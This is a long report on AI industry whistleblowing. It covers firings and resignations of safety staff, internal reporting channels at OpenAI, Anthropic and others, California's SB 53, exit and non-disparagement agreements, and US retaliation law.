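Coxon is probably also the "Anthropic whistleblower" whose testimony CBS News covered that autumn. The title of the CBS video describes someone repeating an earlier warning about AI, which fits him, but the network's report on the OpenAI firings links to the video without naming the witness.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. Few people were better placed to compare OpenAI's test results with what it published. Digital Market Reports (October 2026) quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Because Robinson's criticism was general, OpenAI could respond without discussing any particular report. If he had said that a specific report left out a bad result, the company would have had to defend that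 report, but he might have had to reveal confidential information.

People who resign and employees who speak as a group can state their opinions freely, but often can't disclose the evidence for them. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The fired researchers said 394 of the signers were from OpenAI. Signing such a letter reveals no secrets, and a company can't easily fire hundreds of people for it.

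The firings in October may have made employees more cautious. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three had an interest in saying so, and employees who have gone quiet are hard to count. More than two dozen people still described the safety debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios in November. Because they spoke anonymously, the public had less to check than in a named employee's account, and going to a reporter gave the companies less chance to fix problems before they became news.

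## Reporting channels inside companies

A company can fix a safety problem before it becomes public if someone reports it in time. Most large companies therefore run a reporting channel, such as a hotline, for staff who can't raise a concern with their own manager or have tried without success.

### One report from start to finish

An engineer whose director approved a model's release might discover that the company released it while the monitoring required by its safety framework was off.

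An employee files a report on a website that an outside firm runs for the company. The site gives her a case number and a password so an investigator can send her questions without learning her name. Hiding her name may not be enough, because the facts in a report can identify its author. If only four people could see that monitoring was off, for example, the officer who receives the report has to pass on as little of that detail as possible.

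The officer confirms receipt within a few days and checks whom the report accuses. Because this one accuses the director, he must not see it, and nobody who works for him can investigate it. If it accused the chief executive, it would go to a board committee. The investigator must know enough about monitoring systems to read the logs and must have had no part in the release. She asks for a month of logs instead of one day's so her request doesn't reveal what the engineer noticed.

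If the logs show that another team had a substitute running, the investigator explains this to the engineer. If the logs confirm the report, someone senior to the director decides whether to withdraw the model, and the board learns of the breach and the decision. The engineer gets updates at fixed intervals and can appeal if she thinks the investigator got it wrong. The company keeps the report, the logs and the reasons for its decision so that a regulator can later find out what the company knew and when. It also keeps checking for retaliation. The Future of Life Institute sets a standard of at least twelve months, long enough to include the engineer's next annual review.

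### What SB 53 requires

The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can report anonymously. These employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's rules on frameworks, public statements and incident reports.

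The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. That duty does not extend to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report, although the Act doesn't expressly forbid the company from telling them. The developer must also inform covered employees of their rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

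The Act leaves much of the reporting channel's design to the company. It does not specify who investigates, set a deadline for finishing, or give the employee an appeal. Without a deadline, a company could report every month for a year that its investigation was continuing.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* praises the quarterly reports because they let directors oversee the channel itself. It also warns that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. An engineer who honestly but carelessly misread a dashboard could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the Act if the company identified and fired her.

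The penalties are also small. According to the institute, the maximum state fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the rules on frameworks. A company might face the larger penalty if it described its reporting channel in its published framework and then failed to run the channel.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most complete of the published policies. Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal. Much of what outsiders know about the channels at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from surveys by the Future of Life Institute, which outsiders can't check against the companies' policies. The table shows the position in mid-2026.

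| Company | What the public can read | Who may report | Breaches of the safety framework | Reports to outside authorities | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Included | Allowed without notice to OpenAI; several agencies and California's attorney general named | Banned, with punishment up to dismissal |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Included | Information provided | Banned |
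| Google DeepMind | Google's general Code of Conduct | Staff and extended workforce | Included, by its own account | Allowed, by its own account | Banned |
| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Included, by its own account, with a further procedure in development | Allowed, by its own account | Banned |
| xAI | No policy, only a short statement | Employees | No evidence | "Relevant government agencies", for imminent threats to the public | Banned, by its own account |

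None of the five companies publishes figures on how many people use its channel or what happens to their reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish such statistics every year.

The institute also scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 questions. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps among the top three mean little, because some marks are hard to reconcile with the policies. For example, OpenAI got a zero for anonymous two-way contact, which its policy explicitly offers, and full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, which its policy does not describe.

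The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had also reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revision addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations at least in part. But the revised policy did not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates, its quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report could not tell from the policy.

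OpenAI also handles reports of safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For "AI Safety Concerns", which include breaches of its Preparedness Framework, it sets no deadlines and says its review is "not considered a formal investigation". The Compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision.

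The imagined engineer's report could lead to an investigation or only a review, and compliance staff would have to choose between them before they knew the facts. OpenAI counts any breach of the law, or an intentional breach of its AI safety policies, as misconduct. If someone deliberately left the monitoring off, her report should get an investigation. If someone forgot to turn it on, her report might get only a review, unless OpenAI's SB 53 framework also requires the monitoring, because breaking that framework is illegal.

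OpenAI's list of misconduct also includes media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties, so a colleague could use the same channel to report a whistleblower. OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired in October 2026 of mishandling information. In answer to a Future of Life Institute question that mentioned journalists, OpenAI said its policy broadly protects disclosures to outside parties, but in the attached note it mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI does acknowledge in the policy that going to the media may be protected, but only in the appendix on EU law and only in limited circumstances.

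### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched a campaign in mid-2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reported that five of the campaign's six target companies had published none. OpenAI was the exception. It had released a three-page policy in October 2024 after the controversy over its exit agreements. Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* lists the other five as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

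The campaign asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then evidence of how well those policies work. AIWI argued that such policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs. The call had more than 35 signatories. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that a company it does not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

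Anthropic then published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The campaign may have helped, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when it received the group's criticisms. SB 53 had taken effect less than two weeks before OpenAI published the new version, which gave the company a strong reason to act regardless of the campaign. The other four companies had not published a full policy by mid-2026, and no company had met the second demand.

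### Who acts on a report

A reporting channel is only useful if the report reaches someone who can change the decision. At OpenAI, the Compliance team decides whether to escalate a safety concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which those leaders can override, or to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. AIWI found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the committee, so the people with the clearest power to stop a dangerous release might never see the report.

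Anthropic gives its staff more certainty about where a report will go. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of possible breaches. The same officer approves releases and interprets the policy, so an employee who complains about a release may be complaining about the officer's own decision. To address this, Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

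Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, recording its findings and updating the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Its separate reporting policy lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help an engineer who knows the monitoring was off but isn't sure the rule applied.

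Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, has a less direct role. Anthropic briefs the trustees on its risk reports, and they can request an outside review of one. The policy does not entitle them to the quarterly updates on suspected breaches. They could still learn of a problem from the board or from staff, since Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Those employees can compare the unredacted reports with what the company publishes.

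The other companies' arrangements are less clear. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that, under the procedure it was developing, reports would go to its Chief AI Officer, its Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance group. Reports would therefore reach people with authority, but Meta did not explain what would happen if one of them had approved the release being reported. It is still unclear who at Google DeepMind, other than its executives, could halt a release. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

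### OpenAI's preparedness team

Compliance staff need technical experts to judge a safety report. At OpenAI, the obvious experts were on the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with different senior staff responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity.

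OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but added that the division of the work was not in dispute. Much of the disagreement is about whether several specialists under one head of safety still count as a team.

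OpenAI described the change as streamlining. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist. The change followed another reorganisation in July, which *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported as a merger of safety and research under a new vice-president. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

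There is a reasonable case for the change, because engineers can end up ignoring a central safety team's warnings, while a specialist who works beside them may notice a problem earlier. In early August, OpenAI also slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the Critical threshold. Someone therefore still had the authority to slow the work, but OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision.

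Integration, though, makes it harder to arrange an independent review of a concern raised through the reporting channel. If the best expert on a cyber risk works on the team that built the model, Compliance has to choose between that expert, who has a stake in the answer, and an outsider who knows less. OpenAI could use the embedded evaluators it named in November for some of these reviews, but it hasn't said it will.

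### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that internal reporting works comes from ordinary corporate misconduct. In its 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud by people against their own organisations. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. The typical loss was about half as large at organisations with a hotline. But organisations with a hotline also tend to have better accounting controls, so the hotline can't explain the whole difference.

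In 2018, the accounting researchers Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben published an analysis of more than a million internal reports at US public companies, using records from a large hotline provider. They compared how much each company's staff used the reporting system with the lawsuits the company later faced. Companies with use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This counts against the common assumption that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company, but it is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less.

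Other cases show how a channel can fail. In 2017, US labour officials ordered Wells Fargo to pay about $5.4 million and reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the bank's ethics hotline. In early 2024, an expert panel appointed by the aviation regulator questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems protected staff from retaliation. Reports through Boeing's internal portal rose more than fivefold in the first months of that year, after a fuselage panel blew off one of its planes in flight. The rise could mean that staff trusted the portal more, that they were more worried, or that managers had told everyone to use it. If an AI company published only the number of reports it received, readers would be equally unable to tell why that number had changed.

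US airlines use a reporting system that gives employees more reason to trust the result. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot or mechanic reports a mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the Federal Aviation Administration. The three have to agree on what to do, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an honest mistake reported this way. An AI company could copy this structure with a committee made up of its own compliance officer, an employee representative and an outside evaluator. The evidence from airlines would apply imperfectly to AI companies, because airlines have decades of accident data and a regulator that knows the technology, but evidence from fraud hotlines would apply even less well.

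### Does an internal report mainly warn the company?

Critics argue that reporting internally gives a company time to prepare its defence, because executives learn what the employee knows, and can guess who reported it, before any regulator does. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI quotes the center's explanation that those lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

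*Transformer's Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made this objection to OpenAI's earlier channel, which ran through its legal team. OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge, but AIWI found it unclear how independent that team is from the lawyers and executives. OpenAI also has not ruled out withholding investigation records under attorney-client privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court.

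AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. In more than 90% of them, the whistleblower had reported inside the company. Most employees who report a problem do so inside the company first, so they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were just as risky. The figure therefore isn't strong evidence that internal reporting is more dangerous. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route without facing retaliation.

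The reply to the critics is that only the company can switch the monitoring back on the same day, whereas a regulator might take months. An internal report also creates a record that can be used against the company. SB 53's good-faith defence for false statements is much harder to rely on if an engineer had already told the company in writing that the statement was false.

Whether the reply succeeds depends mostly on whether senior managers already know about the problem. If they don't, the engineer is giving them information they need, and the company has good reason to fix it. If they deliberately left the monitoring off to meet a release date, they learn from her report only that somebody objects. AIWI suggests that before reporting, insiders ask themselves whether managers already know and how the company treated the last person who spoke up. It also suggests that they see an independent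 lawyer before raising anything serious.

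## Confidentiality agreements and their legal limits

An independent lawyer advising the engineer who found that the monitoring was switched off would first ask what she has signed. Four kinds of contract term can keep staff quiet, and an employee may have agreed to all four.

| Term | What it forbids | What breaking it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sharing the company's non-public information, during the job and afterwards | Dismissal, a court order and damages, which a court can triple for wilful misuse of a trade secret |
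| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, even truthfully and from public facts | Damages, or repayment of severance money |
| Exit agreement tied to equity | Usually suing the company, and sometimes criticising it | Equity the employee has already earned |
| Arbitration | Suing in open court, often including group lawsuits | A judge halts the lawsuit and sends it to a private arbitrator |

A non-disparagement agreement forbids an employee from saying "I no longer trust this company to test its models properly." A confidentiality term allows the statement because it reveals no secret. An arbitration clause doesn't restrict speech directly, but it moves disputes into private hearings, so internal emails that a public trial might expose usually stay hidden. A regulator can still sue because it never signed the contract, and bills before Congress would let AI whistleblowers go to court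 too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested, or became the employee's own, after a set period of work. People normally keep vested equity when they leave a company, but OpenAI's separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox, required departing staff with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".

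The release came with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to the Vox report, quoted by Willison (2024), these terms barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* draws on a second Vox story, which described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, leaving little time to get advice.

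Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. TIME valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

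Vox published its first story on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the clause that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. By that account, OpenAI knew about the clause weeks before the first story, but it did not release former employees until 23 May, the day after Vox's second story.

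Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message in which OpenAI told former employees, including Kokotajlo, that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg reported that this released a majority of former employees, so some may still be bound by their agreements.

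Altman's claim of ignorance remains in dispute. Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed documents containing the threat to equity. His signature shows that he had the chance to read the clause, but not that he did. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court that year that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The documents show what OpenAI required of people who left, regardless of what Altman knew.

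### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 an anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm behind the complaint, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's contracts:

- non-disparagement terms with no exception for reports to the SEC;
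- a duty to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- secrecy about agreements that were themselves illegal;
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contains a non-disclosure agreement, require OpenAI to tell current and former staff about their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

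The most serious allegation was that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before contacting a regulator, because asking for consent would alert the company. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman how many employees had requested such consent since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also requested copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). The answers would show whether OpenAI had used the clause in practice.

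No outcome of the complaint has become public. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement, so the lack of news doesn't mean it rejected the complaint. OpenAI's changes would not have ruled out a penalty. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact the people who had signed.

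### What the agreements provide now

AIWI reports that OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its future employment contracts after May 2024. In October of that year, OpenAI (2024) published a policy allowing staff to give government agencies documents as well as information. But OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing the technology's implications for US national security.

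Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. In 2024, a co-founder said the company had never threatened anyone's vested equity, was removing the terms, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Anthropic can revise this policy, so an employee would be better protected if her own contract contained the same promise.

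Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish their standard employment contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether they make similar exceptions.

Equity can keep employees quiet even without a clause restricting criticism. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic did not take back anything he had earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened to do so to its former staff. But an employee in his position has a strong reason to wait until the shares vest, and then a reason to protect their price. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That removes one possible motive for exaggerating how powerful the company's models are, though it isn't evidence that his warnings are right.

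### What companies have good reason to keep secret

A company cannot recall its model weights once someone has copied them, and whoever has the copy can train away the safeguards. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included giving staff only temporary access to weights, with another employee's approval, and planting fake weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026). It published only an outline of the plans to avoid helping attackers. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to stop. A company that does not expect its technical controls to stop every insider has to rely partly on contracts, though a spy would ignore them.

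Companies have some reason to worry about insiders. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accused a former product engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room to capture confidential discussions of OpenAI's technology. Some test results are also dangerous to disclose, because a report explaining how a model helped make a pathogen more infectious could help a reader who has never used the model.

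These are good reasons to protect particular facts, but not to forbid criticism or hide the existence of a contract. Anthropic already applies narrower terms to the outsiders who review its risk reports. The reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

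### Where the law overrides the contract

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to tell the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. It specifically bans enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for this purpose, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). National Law Review reports that the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and that a court has held that it protects investors as well as employees.

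The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so it also treats requiring people to waive these rewards as impeding reports. In May 2026 it fined Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that let former staff take part in investigations but made them give up any reward. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), 148 people had signed, which suggests a fine of $1,000 per agreement, and many earlier penalties were much larger. At $1,000 each, a thousand agreements would cost a company $1 million, which is hardly enough to deter a leading AI developer.

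Rule 21F-17 covers a safety concern only if it involves a possible securities violation. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can rely on the rule if the company may have misled investors about the danger, but not if it described the danger honestly and released the model anyway.

Federal law also gives people immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from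 an employee it failed to notify.

The immunity from trade secret claims applies only when a person reports a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover reports about a decision that is dangerous but lawful. It also does not block other kinds of claims, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported wrongdoing to the government, but they may ask whether that person took more documents than the report required.

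The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can discuss pay, hours and staffing with one another and with reporters. The Act excludes contractors and supervisors, so it may not protect a researcher who has authority to discipline or direct a team. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering severance in return for a broad promise of silence, though the Board often reverses such rulings when its majority changes.

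Labour law protects staff who raise a safety concern about lawful conduct only if the concern is also about working conditions. In 2004 the US National Labor Relations Board refused to protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had complained about the patients' welfare and not their own conditions. AI staff who object to working 90-hour weeks to finish a shortened test therefore have a stronger claim to protection than staff who object only that the shortened test endangers the public.

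SB 331, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), is one of two relevant state laws. It limits non-disparagement and separation agreements for employees of any rank. According to the law firm AALRR, terms that restrict disclosure must state that the employee may discuss harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". The law does not limit whom the employee may tell, so it can cover a conversation with a reporter. But it concerns unlawful acts in the workplace, so it does not protect an employee who discloses a lawful safety decision. Employers may also still protect trade secrets and other confidential information unrelated to such acts.

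SB 53 protects some reports about lawful decisions. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An employee with reasonable cause may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. However, only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, and the permitted recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators.

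### One test report and four possible recipients

Suppose a tester in California has a confidential report showing that a new model broke into 9 of 20 mock networks. The company's system card gives the figure as 2. She has checked the dates, and both documents describe the same version of the model, so safeguards added in a later version don't explain the difference. She reasonably suspects that the company has made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

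She can give her own lawyer the report in confidence to investigate that suspicion, even if it contains trade secrets. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access, so her position is much weaker if she bypassed an access control to get the file. She should also avoid taking unrelated documents. OpenAI (2026), for instance, treats removing documents from its systems as theft "unless protected by law". A lawyer can advise her on what she needs before she copies anything.

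She can also give the report to California's attorney general. The trade secret immunity applies because she suspects a violation. If her job makes her a covered employee, SB 53 also prevents the company from using her contract to stop her. If the company may have used the false figure to attract investors, she can report this to the SEC as well.

If the system card were accurate but she thought the release was too dangerous, the trade secret immunity would no longer clearly apply. As a covered employee, she could still report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but it would be safer to describe the danger without explaining how the model works.

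None of these laws gives her a general right to hand the report to an outside evaluator. She may share it if the company has authorised her to, for example because the evaluator has a contract to examine those tests. Otherwise, she could ask a manager to approve the disclosure, or the evaluator could request the results through its own access. The trade secret immunity also covers disclosures made "indirectly" to a government official, so she might argue that the evaluator was only passing the report on to a regulator. Relying on that argument would be a considerable risk, because courts have not settled whether it applies to AI evaluators.

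An employee has the least protection if she gives the report to a journalist. Neither the trade secret immunity nor Rule 21F-17 covers disclosures to the press, and the company could dismiss her or sue her for breach of contract. Criminal trade secret theft would be harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that she meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that her actions would harm the owner.

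She is safer telling the reporter facts that are already public, or giving her own opinion if she hasn't signed a non-disparagement agreement. If she isn't a supervisor, she and her colleagues can also describe how the release schedule affected their hours. Under SB 331, she might be able to say that she believes the company published a false result, even if she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, but a court would have to decide whether a false system card counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace". She would still be unwise to hand over the document.

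## Protection from retaliation in United States law

A company may be able to fire an employee for reporting a danger even when it can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against her. Most American employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Such an employee is protected only if a law prohibits retaliation for the kind of report she made.

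A law against retaliation has to specify whom it protects, what they may report, how sure they must be that it is true, and who may receive the report. An employee who is right about a danger but reports it to someone the law does not cover can be fired and have no legal claim. The law also has to specify who must prove why the employer acted and what remedies a court can order.

Five existing laws matter most to people who work on AI:

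| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Who may receive the report | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, a court order, legal fees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of any law or regulation | Any government agency, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, damages, legal fees |
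| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and some other federal fraud | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
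| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who report to the SEC | A violation of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |

All five protect an employee who reasonably believed what she reported, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### SB 53's whistleblower section

The safety-framework duties in California's SB 53 apply to large developers, but its ban on retaliation covers every developer that trains a model above the Act's computing threshold, regardless of revenue. The ban protects only a "covered employee", defined in the Act as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

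No court has decided which jobs that includes. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, in this part of the Act, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. A broad reading could therefore make anyone who works on information security a covered employee, while a narrow one might include only the team that works on catastrophic risk. The institute thinks the broad wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

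A covered employee may report a breach of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger can come from an unreleased model, because the Act covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, however, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The institute notes that a cyberattack of any size does not count if a human directs it, and that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count as a single incident. The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which could matter to an employee worried about military use.

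The institute fears that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk meets this threshold. The Act requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, not a calculation. But an employee deciding whether to risk her job has no earlier rulings that show how much evidence a judge would require about a disaster that has never happened.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but it is not on the list of recipients to whom a covered employee may report a danger. An employee would be safer reporting to the attorney general, whose whistleblower hotline the Act lets her use. Her report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of such reports every year.

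If the company punishes her, a court decides the case in two steps. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision even if the company had other reasons. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing.

This rule helps with the main difficulty in the OpenAI dismissals, which is that the company holds most of the evidence about how it treats other staff. A developer that fires a covered employee for sharing a document has to show that it would have fired a colleague who shared the same document but raised no concerns. The employee still has to complete the first step, which will be hard if she can't show that the people who fired her knew about her report.

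She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that puts her back in her job while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

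### What covered employees get and what everyone gets

Descriptions of SB 53 differ on how many people it protects. Transparency International U.S. (2025), in a letter for a coalition of whistleblower groups, wrote that the Act protects "employees who flag catastrophic risks", which suggests that any employee may do so. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold. The text of the Act supports neither description completely:

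- A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger even if it is lawful. She may also report any breach of the Act, such as a broken safety framework or a false statement about risk, however small the danger.
- Any other employee may report a breach of the Act, because SB 53 expressly preserves her rights under Labor Code 1102.5. She has no protection under either law if she reports a danger that breaks no law.
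- A contractor has no protection under either law, unless a court finds that the contractor is really an employee.

An earlier draft of the bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, but the legislature removed those protections before passing the Act. The change matters because, as the institute notes, AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and test them for dangerous abilities.

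The main defence of the narrow definition is that people responsible for risk can judge it best and so will make better-informed reports. This is a good reason to protect them, but it only weakly supports leaving others out. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes badly informed reports, and a contractor hired to attack a model may know more about its dangers than the employee who manages the contract.

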